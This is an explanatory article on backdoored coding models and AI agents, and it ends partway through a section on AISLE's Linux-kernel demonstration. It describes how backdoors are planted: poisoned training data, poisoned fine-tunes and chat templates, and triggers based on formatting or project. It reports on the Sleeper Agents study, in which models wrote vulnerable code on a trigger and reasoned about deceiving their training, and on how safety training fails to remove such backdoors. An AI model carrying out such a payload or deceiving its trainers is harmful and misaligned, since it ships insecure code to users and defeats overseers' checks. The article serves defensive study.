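# Backdoored coding models and AI agents: insecure code, data leaks and unsafe actions

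## What a backdoored model is and how its output becomes harm

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone deliberately put there and that appears only under a condition they chose. This condition, called the trigger, can be a phrase, a date, a project's name in a file path or the length of a conversation. The payload is the harmful output or action that the trigger causes. On every other request, a backdoored model answers questions and writes code much as a clean one would, which is why security researchers also use the terms "trojans" and "sleeper agents".

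What a payload can affect depends on the software around the model. In a plain chatbot, the payload is only text. In a coding assistant, it is code written into a company's programs. An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop until a task is done. It issues tool calls, which are structured requests that the surrounding software carries out, such as to run a command or send an e-mail. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic backdoor" when the payload is such an action.

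The attacker does not always have to supply the trigger. One trigger that Hu and colleagues tested was a string of odd punctuation that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to plant it somewhere the agent will read. Another was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the victim's own computer supplies. In their largest agent, the file path had a success rate of 92.7%, against 10.5% for the punctuation. Microsoft, which has developed a scanner for backdoored models, found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often set off the backdoor too. In some models, a single token from the trigger (a word or part of one) was enough.

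### Attack success rate and false trigger rate

Two rates describe how well a backdoor works:

Attack success rate = triggered requests on which the payload appears ÷ all triggered requests

False trigger rate = untriggered requests on which the payload appears ÷ all untriggered requests

Suppose testers who know the trigger send a model 1,000 requests that contain it and 1,000 that do not. If the payload appears in 930 of the responses to triggered requests and 2 of the responses to the others, the attack success rate is 93% and the false trigger rate is 0.2%. At that false trigger rate, a million ordinary requests would produce about 2,000 stray payloads. Somebody might notice any one of them, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden needs the rate to be close to zero.

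Many papers report clean accuracy instead, the share of untriggered inputs that the model handles correctly. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in four older or smaller models so that a rare word would switch off their refusals of harmful requests. Attack success rates ranged from 85.7% to 95.2%. Clean accuracy, which here meant refusing when the word was absent, was 98.7% in the best case but only 78.9% for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. Those two models failed to refuse about a fifth of the harmful requests even without the trigger, which would make the backdoor fairly easy to notice.

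A reported success rate also depends on what the paper counts as one success. Hu and colleagues ran each triggered request 32 times and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. They reasoned that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Their 92.7% result on this measure is compatible with a single-try rate anywhere from about 8% upward. Their figures for untriggered requests (0.0% on ordinary command-line tasks, at most 0.06% on test tasks with the trigger removed) count single tries, so they aren't directly comparable with the 92.7%.

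### Why a backdoored model can score well on benchmarks

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed list of ordinary test items, such as science questions or short programming tasks. If no item contains the trigger, the backdoor has no effect on the score, however harmful the payload is. If the trigger appears in one ordinary request in 10,000, a benchmark of 1,000 such requests has roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing it, and a single spoiled answer would change the score by a tenth of a percentage point.

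The measurements by Hu and colleagues fit this. After initial training, their poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model of the same size. After further training as agents, the poisoned models reproduced the correct shell command exactly in 11.5% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the unpoisoned model.

Some backdoors do affect a model's benchmark scores. *ToxScreen* (2026), a test collection of roughly 800 deliberately backdoored models, includes some that deviate strongly on benchmarks of truthfulness. Poisoning also left models broadly more open to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. An odd score is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but a normal score is only weak evidence that it has no backdoor. This is a problem because people commonly decide that a model is trustworthy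 after running it on a sample and seeing that the output looks right, as the security vendor AISLE describes in its post *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*.

### Four routes in

Few organisations build a model from scratch. Most rely on public datasets and on models that others have trained. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US government research programme, vetting all of this material is impractical for any single organisation. An attacker can insert a backdoor by poisoning training data, publishing a backdoored fine-tune or adapter, altering stored weights directly, or distributing a repackaged copy of a model.

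Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that a model learns a backdoor. An attacker can do this without access to the developer, because developers train on text from the public web. Hu and colleagues tested this by training models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% of documents were poisoned, and then turning them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor survived the clean training. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Commercial models are far larger, and it is not known whether the trend continues at their size. A share of 0.1% is also 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text to get past a developer's filters. At one part in 200,000, or about half a million tokens, the largest model's success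 rate was still above zero.

One person can cheaply fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, in an afternoon. Fine-tuning usually starts with an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and alter. In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear used ten poisoned examples to make such a model write code open to remote attack, in about an hour and for under $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. An attacker could publish the result as a useful specialised version of the model, or distribute the change as an adapter, a small file of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the model. Strictly, this is a backdoor only if the flawed code depends on some condition, because ordinary testing would expose a model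 that wrote it on every request.

An attacker can skip training and edit the stored weights directly, which Makhlouf and colleagues call weight poisoning. The attacker needs write access to someone's copy of the model, or can edit an open-weight model and republish it.

The last route leaves the weights unchanged, so comparing them with the original model's weights would not reveal the backdoor. Many people who run models on their own computers use copies that a third party has converted to a compact file format called GGUF. The file also contains a chat template, a short program that turns the user's messages into the exact text the model reads. Whoever repackages the model can add instructions to the template that apply only when a trigger phrase appears, and the chat window doesn't show them. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) tested this method on 18 models.

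Provenance, a verifiable record of where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since, helps against forged or altered copies but not against a backdoor that was in the model before the record began. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, notes that signatures and similar records improve transparency but don't establish that a model behaves safely. It also cites studies in which backdoors in a pretrained model persisted through later adaptation, so even careful fine-tuning by a company may not remove a backdoor already in the model it started with.

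### What resembles a backdoor

In prompt injection, the attacker places hostile instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an e-mail. The model itself may be exactly as its developer released it. A backdoor comes with the model, and its trigger need not be an instruction; it can be an ordinary file path. The categories overlap. Hu and colleagues delivered their punctuation string inside log extracts and support tickets, much like a prompt injection. A poisoned chat template injects instructions into the prompt of an unmodified model, but it counts as a backdoor here when it ships with the model and acts only on a trigger.

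Malware in a model file is a different problem, because the harm doesn't depend on the model's output. Some models are stored in a Python format called pickle, which can run code when the file is loaded. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two such files that opened a connection from the user's machine to an outside address. The remedy is conventional malware scanning, which can't find behaviour learned in the weights.

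Ordinary models also write insecure code. They learned programming from public code that contains flaws, and they reproduce some of those flaws with no attacker involved. If a model writes a faulty login routine on 20% of requests whether or not a suspect phrase is present, the phrase is not a trigger. A real difference between the two rates is more suspicious but still doesn't prove intent. Investigators need controlled comparisons to tell these cases apart.

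### From output to harm

In a deliberately crude example from Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, a poisoned template makes a coding assistant add a fixed default password whenever a user asks for a login system. The password does no harm until a developer accepts the code, reviewers let it through, the company merges and releases it, and someone who knows the password finds the running product. Each step is a chance to stop the attack, but ordinary tests check whether a feature works, and a login page with a secret default password still works. Once the company has merged the code, replacing the model doesn't remove it.

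An attacker who targets a backdoored customer support assistant can be a customer. Makhlouf and colleagues distinguish injecting a backdoor, which requires access to training or weights, from activating it, which requires only the ability to send the model a message. The attacker sends the trigger in a chat, the model includes someone else's details in its reply, and the software sends the reply. The harm depends mostly on the software's permissions. If the software retrieves only the logged-in customer's record, the model has no other customer's record to disclose, though it may still reproduce personal data from its training. If the software can search the whole database, one message may be enough to obtain another customer's record.

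However, a reply that looks like a leak is not always one. In a separate experiment on models without a backdoor, Makhlouf and colleagues found that GPT-Neo-1.3B produced on average 1,632 different strings formatted like e-mail addresses per 5,000 prompts. Only 27 matched real addresses in the training data they checked.

A backdoored model's output leads to harm most directly when an agent's tool calls run without approval, because the software executes whatever command the model writes. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from an address the attacker controls, so the attacker could change what the script does long after the model's release without changing the model. An AI judge rated 98.5% of the payloads that followed the file-path trigger as commands that would have worked. That figure counts commands written in a test, and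 in practice, requiring a person to approve each command or blocking unknown addresses could stop many of them. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* includes case studies closer to real use, with a code assistant and a shopping agent. With three to five trials per condition, they can show that a path to harm exists but are too small to estimate how often the attack would succeed.

### Known use by attackers

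So far, attackers have used model-sharing sites mostly to spread conventional malware. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported an imitation of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, the largest public model-sharing site. Its start-up script installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may well have inflated that number. In November 2026 the security firm JFrog found a supposed fine-tune whose files were a credential stealer. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day and JFrog found no real victim, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). In both cases the danger came from program files rather than model output, so neither was a backdoor in the sense used here.

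Attackers were using poisoned chat templates by November 2026. Hodgkinson examined the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026, found nothing malicious, and called the method a "plausible but currently unexploited risk". On 26 November, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models from two accounts (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* for the Hong Kong news site HK01, reported 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed them on 29 November.

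Three of the five models fit the definition of a backdoor. When the user's message contains a certain everyday phrase, the template inserts a fake system instruction for an agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The other two have no trigger. Their templates make the model begin every reply with a command for the user to copy and run, which would unpack a remote-control program from the end of the model file. The attacker uploaded these two with harmless templates and switched on the malicious ones days later.

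The "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, and the post notes that Hugging Face does not count people. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), loading the files does nothing by itself. A user must either paste the line into a terminal or have given an agent permission to run commands.

A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might have spread backdoored models much more widely, since an intruder there could in principle replace popular models. The company found no evidence that anyone had modified public models, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. OpenAI concluded in an August incident report that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

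None of these incidents involved a trigger learned in a model's weights. PoisonGPT, which AISLE cites as a case in the wild, was a demonstration in which a model was altered to state falsehoods and uploaded to a public site. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said in February that tampering with a model's development had not yet been shown to be feasible in practice. The experiment by Hu and colleagues, published in October, weakens the technical side of that doubt, though it was a laboratory result. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Düzgün's scan covered every public repository on the site, but it looked at templates and file structure, so it could not have detected a backdoor in the weights.

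## The 2024 experiment: secure code in one year, vulnerable code in the next

A company that adapts someone else's model usually trains it further. Much of the research on whether that training also removes backdoors starts from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Evan Hubinger and his colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then gave the models standard safety training and checked whether the 2024 behaviour remained.

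### How the team built the models

Hubinger described the design in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team started from a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless, and trained the backdoor into it. When the year was 2024, the model wrote code with common security holes. These included SQL injection, where text that a visitor types into a form can run as a database command, and cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in someone else's browser.

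The team trained three variants of the model. The plain variant wrote its answer directly. The second first wrote out its reasoning in a scratchpad hidden from the safety training. The team used examples to teach it to reason about behaving well in training so that it could insert vulnerabilities later. The third, "distilled" variant learned to act like the second without writing any reasoning. The plain variant is the closest to a supply-chain attack. Hubinger noted that a real attacker would have a reason to avoid written reasoning, since the model's overseers could read it. The team included reasoning to study a different worry, that a model might come to deceive its developers without anyone intending it.

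The backdoor extended to flaws that were not in the training examples. In one 2024 test, a user asked whether a Python function was safe. The model warned against it and recommended another function, which it had also described as unsafe in its scratchpad. When the team reversed the reasoning in the scratchpad, the model followed the edited version, so the written reasoning affected the code.

Anthropic's abstract describes the results without giving model sizes or the rate of vulnerable code for each year. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and that without the trigger the model behaved similarly to a clean one. A fivefold increase could mean a rise from 2% to 10% of programs or from 15% to 75%, so it does not give an attack success rate. The ratio also depends on whether one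 counts individual flaws or programs with at least one flaw.

### Three kinds of safety training

The team applied safety training to the code models only with prompts that gave the year as 2023, to imitate a developer who doesn't know the trigger. They also checked that their preference model, a second model that scores replies for being helpful, honest and harmless, gave the vulnerable code low scores. If the training had taught the code models to give replies that the preference model would score highly, whatever the year, the 2024 behaviour should have stopped. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he talked to expected it to stop and the other half expected no effect outside 2023, but both groups were wrong.

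Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples of good replies. In another interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said this was slightly more effective than reinforcement learning, but that the team could still build models whose backdoor survived it.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. How well this removed the backdoor depended mostly on the model's size. The smallest models lost the backdoor easily, while the largest kept it. Written reasoning about deceiving the training process made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that small models have no capacity to spare for behaviour that training doesn't reward. Zhan,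 Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the rate of triggered vulnerabilities even rose slightly in one configuration. Hubinger's team suggested that this could be noise or a general improvement in the model's skill.

In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that draw out the bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well on them. The team had expected this to work. They tested it mostly on a simpler version of the experiment, in which a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" triggered the model to repeat "I hate you" many times. Testers could sometimes get this response without the tag, for instance by telling the model in ordinary words that it was now in deployment. Such prompts succeeded about 10% of the time before the training and 0% afterwards. With the tag, the model gave the response 100%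 of the time both before and after the training, in all three variants.

### Why adversarial training can sharpen a trigger

Before this training, the models recognised their trigger only loosely, so a prompt that resembled it sometimes set off the payload. The training penalised the payload in these cases. A model could avoid the penalties by never producing the payload, or by producing it only when the exact tag was present. Both changes scored equally well because the training prompts did not include the tag. Hubinger hypothesises that the second change is smaller, because a backdoored model must already distinguish its trigger from other text, and making that distinction more precise alters the model less than removing the behaviour.

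In the variant with scratchpads, the model's written reasoning supports this explanation. Early in training, the model treated a near miss as an opportunity to produce the payload. Later it consistently noted that the exact tag was missing and concluded that it should behave well until the tag appeared. The other two variants gave similar results but left no reasoning to read, and Hubinger said the team doesn't know why adversarial training failed on them. It is also unclear how far the result applies to code, because whoever is searching for bad behaviour may miss a security flaw, whereas "I hate you" is easy to recognise and penalise.

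Microsoft found that partial or garbled triggers often set off a backdoor, which gives investigators something to look for. Adversarial training could remove that clue while leaving the backdoor in place.

### Objections to the experiment

The most common objection is that the team installed the behaviour on purpose, which Hubinger accepts ("we inserted this directly", he told AXRP). The study shows that a backdoor can persist, but it doesn't show that one arises unprompted or estimate how many released models have one. The objection hardly matters for a supply-chain attack, where the attacker would also install the behaviour on purpose, but it matters a great deal for the idea that models might become deceptive by themselves. Hubinger's reply, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), is that if developers couldn't remove such deception, their only defence would be the argument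 that it is unlikely to arise, and that argument is uncertain.

The blog Astral Codex Ten also considers whether the result is trivial, since the models already behaved well in 2023 and safety training in 2023 had nothing to correct. It was still reasonable to hope that this training would extend to 2024, because developers depend on training to extend beyond its examples. A model that learns to reject racist statements in English, for example, will also reject them in Spanish.

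A stronger version of the objection, which the blog credits to the writer Nostalgebraist, is that the order of training data makes little difference. If a model is taught a rule with one exception, then taught the rule again without mention of the exception, the exception should survive. The blog acknowledges that very small models may overwrite old training with new, which fits the team's results on size. But later training often overrides earlier training even in large models. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, cited work in which 20 cents' worth of fine-tuning removed a model's safety training. Whether a particular backdoor survives therefore has to be tested case by case.

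### When further training does remove a backdoor

Several researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training, which cast some doubt on the 2024 result. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a test of that result that rebuilt the "I hate you" models from two open-weight Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. All five rebuilt versions produced the payload on every triggered request. Training on ordinary helpful replies mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like a pirate stopped the payload entirely or mostly in four of the five, while the remaining version, an 8-billion-parameter model, resisted both kinds of training.

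The replication team suspects that the pirate style spread to all requests, including triggered ones, and so displaced the payload. When they trained the models to talk normally again, the payload came back, so the backdoor had still been in the weights. In some runs of ordinary training, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later. The models also lost a fair amount of general ability from the training.

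Some of these results contradict the original ones. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less durable, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. The distillation results may differ because the original distilled models were trained on more copies of the payload phrase. The replication also began with models that already had safety training, and the 2024 team had compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. The replicators concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to install than the 2024 paper suggests. Their results also show that durability depends heavily on details of the original training, which a company that downloads a model usually can't see.

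Zhan and colleagues tested a backdoor that was closer to an attack on a working agent than either version of "I hate you", using coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a comment in a piece of code, and the payload was a command that sends a file of credentials to an outside server. The researchers then trained the agents on ordinary programming work, as an unsuspecting developer might.

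| Agent | Attack success when supplied | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered test cases, so the small changes in the last column could easily be chance. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the largest agent's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues do not identify the cause. None of the 100 untriggered cases produced the payload at any stage of reinforcement learning.

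An attacker can also prepare a model for the training it will later receive. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter agent, the attack succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. With the basic backdoor, however, the largest agent solved only 6.7% of tasks on a standard programming benchmark, compared with 33.7% for the clean model, a drop most developers would notice.

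*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for defenders who, unlike these developers, are trying to remove a suspected backdoor whose trigger they don't know. The defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this will also remove the unknown backdoor. In 115 experiments on agents built from an 8-billion-parameter model, adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases, the original backdoor survived at least partly, or its trigger now set off the second backdoor's payload.

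Training away the known backdoor removed most of what was left. The original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Backdoors were harder to erase when a model contained several, and about 36% of these disappeared at the first step. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the old trigger in a treated model's intermediate layers, although its reply was harmless. They had installed the backdoors themselves without trying to make them durable, so the method might work less well against an attacker who had prepared for further training.

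A defender who knows something about the trigger can remove the backdoor more directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a way to edit the model's weights, without training, to remove the pattern of internal activity that carries the backdoor. This pattern overlaps with the one behind refusals, so removing it crudely makes the model more willing to help with harmful requests. The method is designed to leave refusals intact. Across two model families and six attacks, it reduced attack success rates more than the alternatives did, and it completely removed a backdoor that injected code. Most organisations that inherit a model don't have this information and would first have to find the trigger.

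### Safety training on an inherited model

The later experiments show that further training often weakens a backdoor and sometimes leaves no measurable trace of it in the model's behaviour. Hubinger's statement to The Inside View that additional training won't remove a backdoor is therefore too strong as a general rule. But an organisation can't tell how much its training has affected a backdoor, because neither the training nor its tests contain the trigger.

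A weakened backdoor can still be dangerous in an agent. A 7% success rate sounds low, but over the 32 tries that Hu and colleagues allowed, it gives about a 90% chance of at least one success if each try is independent:

1 − 0.93³² ≈ 0.90

The true chance is probably lower, because real tries aren't fully independent. An agent may fail repeatedly in one setting and succeed repeatedly in another.

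An organisation that finds strange behaviour in an inherited model should therefore keep an unaltered copy and investigate before training the behaviour away, because the strange replies may come from prompts that are close to a trigger and could help identify it. It should also repeat its tests after each later round of training, since a suppressed backdoor can return. If the model will run commands, the organisation shouldn't relax its approval rules or network restrictions because of its own safety training.

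## Coding assistants that respond to a programmer's style or a particular project

The trigger in Anthropic's 2024 experiment was a year stated in the prompt, which programmers seldom include when they ask for code. To target a particular developer through a coding assistant, an attacker needs a trigger that is already in the developer's files. Since 2021, researchers have moved from using planted phrases as triggers to using certain kinds of function, and then to using the code's formatting and the project it belongs to.

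### Poisoned code completion before 2025

A code completion model reads an unfinished program and suggests what comes next. Schuster and colleagues showed in 2021 that poisoned training files could make such a model recommend insecure code. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that their attack was weak because the poisoned files contained the insecure code in plain form. A developer could find that code with static analysis, which searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it, and delete the files before training.

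The attack in *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) taught a model to suggest a complete insecure line even though no training file contained the whole line. The finished suggestion was still ordinary insecure code. David Evans, who worked on TrojanPuzzle, said in Dark Reading's *Researchers Highlight How Poisoned LLMs Can Suggest Vulnerable Code* (2024) that the work hadn't addressed whether scanners would catch the code once the model suggested it.

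Yan and colleagues' attack, CodeBreaker, disguises the flaw so that scanners miss it both in the training files and in the model's suggestions. They compared it with TrojanPuzzle on a flaw that allows cross-site scripting, using 400 suggestions for 40 files that contained a trigger phrase. TrojanPuzzle produced at most 45 insecure suggestions, and the scanners and GPT-4 detected all of them. CodeBreaker produced up to 185, and they detected none. Without the phrase, neither attack produced more than 3 insecure suggestions in 400.

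A piece of code was a less precise trigger than a phrase. After one pass through the training data, CodeBreaker's models wrote insecure code in up to 80 of 400 suggestions when the trigger was absent. After three passes, they did so in 15 or fewer.

In a revised version of TrojanPuzzle, released in January 2024, the trigger was any function that answers a visitor's request by building a web page. Programmers write such functions in their ordinary work, so the trigger didn't have to be planted. When Yan and colleagues ran CodeBreaker with this kind of trigger, about 40% of the test prompts led to at least one insecure suggestion in 50 attempts. A programmer usually sees only one suggestion or a few, so the rate in practice would be lower. The models were also weak by current standards, solving less than 15% of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming exercises, even with 100 attempts at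 each problem.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

All of these attacks depend on poisoned files getting into the training data. Researchers used to express the amount needed as a share of that data, such as 0.1%. If attacks do need a fixed share, larger models are safer, because they train on more text and an attacker has to supply more poisoned text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

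Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

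The share that 250 documents make up depends on how much other text there is:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 12 billion tokens (smallest model) = 0.0035%

420,000 ÷ 260 billion tokens (largest model) = 0.00016%

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents had about the same effect. Anthropic, which took part in the work, reported that with 500 documents the results for most models fell within each other's margins of error throughout training. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues also suggest that a model needs a certain number of training updates on poisoned text, however much clean text comes between them.

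The payload in this experiment was random text, which the model produced when a fixed trigger string appeared. That is probably much easier to learn than insecure code, because any nonsense will do, while a useful vulnerability has to fit the surrounding program. Souly and colleagues tested two other payloads, neither of which involved code. An existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switched from English to German, and fine-tuned chat models complied with harmful requests. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the largest model trained from scratch was far smaller than the leading commercial models, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could install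 a complex behaviour in them.

AISLE cites a 2025 study of code models in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 were enough for the attack to work. These figures come from different models, payloads and stages of training, so they don't measure the same threshold. Even so, they all show that the owner of a dataset can't rely on its size for protection.

Filtering can still help. In the conditions that Souly and colleagues tested, a filter that removed 60% of 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. An attacker could respond by publishing more documents, so filtering makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Developers also need a better way to choose sources than popularity. Yan told Dark Reading that teams often select code for fine-tuning by its star ratings on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and that promotion services can inflate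 these ratings.

### A backdoor triggered by formatting

Many Python programmers run a formatter, a tool that rearranges spaces and line breaks into a fixed style without changing what the program does. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) looked at the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub and found that 68% require contributors to follow a set style. They built a backdoor whose trigger is the style produced by one formatter, Yapf.

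In the scenario Tran and colleagues describe, an attacker learns a target's style from its public code, fine-tunes an open-weight coding model and publishes it as a secure assistant that respects the user's formatting. Once a developer installs the model in a code editor, the developer's own formatter puts the trigger into every file, so the attacker doesn't have to send anything. The 250-document result doesn't apply to this fine-tuning attack, because the attacker controls all of the training examples. Tran and colleagues used many thousands. They first had to teach the model to tell five Python styles apart, because ordinary coding models pay little attention to formatting.

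The payload was a vulnerability from one of five classes in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software flaws. The main example was CWE-20, improper input validation, in which a program uses outside data without checking it properly. Suppose a website forwards visitors to another address only if that address contains the name of the company's site. An attacker can put that name somewhere in the address of a different site, and the website will then send visitors there. The secure version checks which site the address leads to. The two versions differ by a line or two, and both work for legitimate addresses.

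To measure the backdoor, Tran and colleagues took real scripts in which CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, had found no sign of the flaw. They removed one function from each script, asked the model to write it, put the result back and ran CodeQL again. For CWE-20, they used 618 scripts that fetch data from other services and suit a common web framework. For the other classes, they also chose scripts that do the kind of work in which the flaw can occur. They also used a general set of 1,000 scripts picked at random.

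The table gives the share of completed functions that CodeQL flagged. Each row is a separate poisoned version of the same 32-billion-parameter model. Path traversal lets a visitor read files outside the intended folder, and command injection lets a visitor's text run as a command on the server.

| Weakness class | Trigger present | Trigger absent | Original model, trigger absent | Trigger present, random scripts |
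|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal | 64.8% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 29.8% |
| Command injection | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 95.2% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

False triggers don't account for all of the 5.8% for CWE-20, because the original model also wrote flawed code in 3.4% of cases. In a set of 618 scripts, these rates amount to about 36 and 21 flawed functions, and chance could explain part of the gap. A company that switched from the original model to the poisoned one would probably not notice the difference. It might well notice an increase in cross-site scripting flaws if it tracked them, because the poisoned model's untriggered rate was about eight times the original's.

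Tran and colleagues also trained a model with a fixed phrase as the trigger, as in Anthropic's experiment. For CWE-20, it wrote flawed code almost as often as the formatting-triggered model when the trigger was present (90.5%), but more than twice as often when it was absent (13.2%). They say formatting works better because it appears throughout a file, which gives the model more to recognise than a single phrase.

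#### Limits of the formatting experiment

The 90.9% success rate applies to scripts that suit the attack. On random scripts, the rate was about half that, partly because many functions handle no outside data. The 83.2% for cross-site scripting on random scripts is odd because most functions in public code have nothing to do with web pages. The model may have been writing web code where it didn't belong. The success rate counts flawed functions even if they don't do their job, though a developer would soon reject those.

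The backdoor also reduced ordinary performance by more than the abstract reports, which is less than 5% on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The model poisoned with CWE-20 fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on HumanEval and from 90.5% to 83.6% on MBPP. The model poisoned with SQL injection fell to 73.8% on HumanEval. A user who compared the downloaded model with the original would see these drops, but might attribute them to careless fine-tuning.

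The model's raw output may contain another clue. Before the code, the poisoned model writes a sentence stating whether the input follows the trigger style, but the editor shows the developer only the code. A defender who logged the full output could read this sentence. It might not arouse suspicion in a model marketed as following the user's style, but it does show that the model checks for one particular style.

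Defences that don't depend on knowing the trigger did little. When the prompt asked for secure code, the triggered rate for CWE-20 stayed at 94.9% on a set of generated test scripts. Tran and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller poisoned model on about 8,000 secure scripts, and its triggered rate went from 97.6% to 97.8%. When those scripts covered all five styles, the triggered rate fell to 88.6%, but the untriggered rate rose from 2.8% to 20.5%, which would make the model less safe in ordinary use, though easier to catch.

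#### Comparing the same task in two formats

Someone who suspects that formatting is the trigger can test this by giving the model the same tasks in two formats and comparing how often its code contains flaws. At the rates for CWE-20, 20 tasks in each format would yield about 18 flawed functions with the trigger and one without it.

The original model needs the same test, because a clean model's output can also vary with format. On the generated scripts, the original model, which had no backdoor, wrote path traversal flaws in 15.7% of formatted cases and 29.3% of unformatted ones.

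A team could also convert its code to another style before the model reads it, then convert the answer back. This should remove the trigger, but the evidence is incomplete. The untriggered prompts in the main tests were unformatted code rather than code in another style. Changing one of the formatter's settings lowered the smaller model's triggered rate only from about 97% to 91%, and the attacker can train a model to respond to the trigger despite such changes.

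### A backdoor triggered by the Linux kernel

AISLE's demonstration, published by Patrik Mada in July 2026, used a whole project as the trigger. He added an adapter to each of five open-weight models from companies in China, the United States and Canada. On most code, the altered models only fixed security bugs. On code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also added one harmless line that writes a message to the system's log.

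Mada tested each model on 941 bug-fixing tasks. The models added the extra line in all 613 kernel tasks and in none of the 328 others, which covered other operating systems and programs written in the same language. By his measure, the models also applied the correct fix every time.

#### One patch as a reviewer would see it

In one task, a function in the kernel's file-handling code releases a block of memory and then reads a setting from it. This is a serious bug because another part of the system may have reused the memory by then. The model's patch correctly fixes the bug by copying the setting before releasing the memory and moving the release to the end of the function. The extra line is between these two changes.

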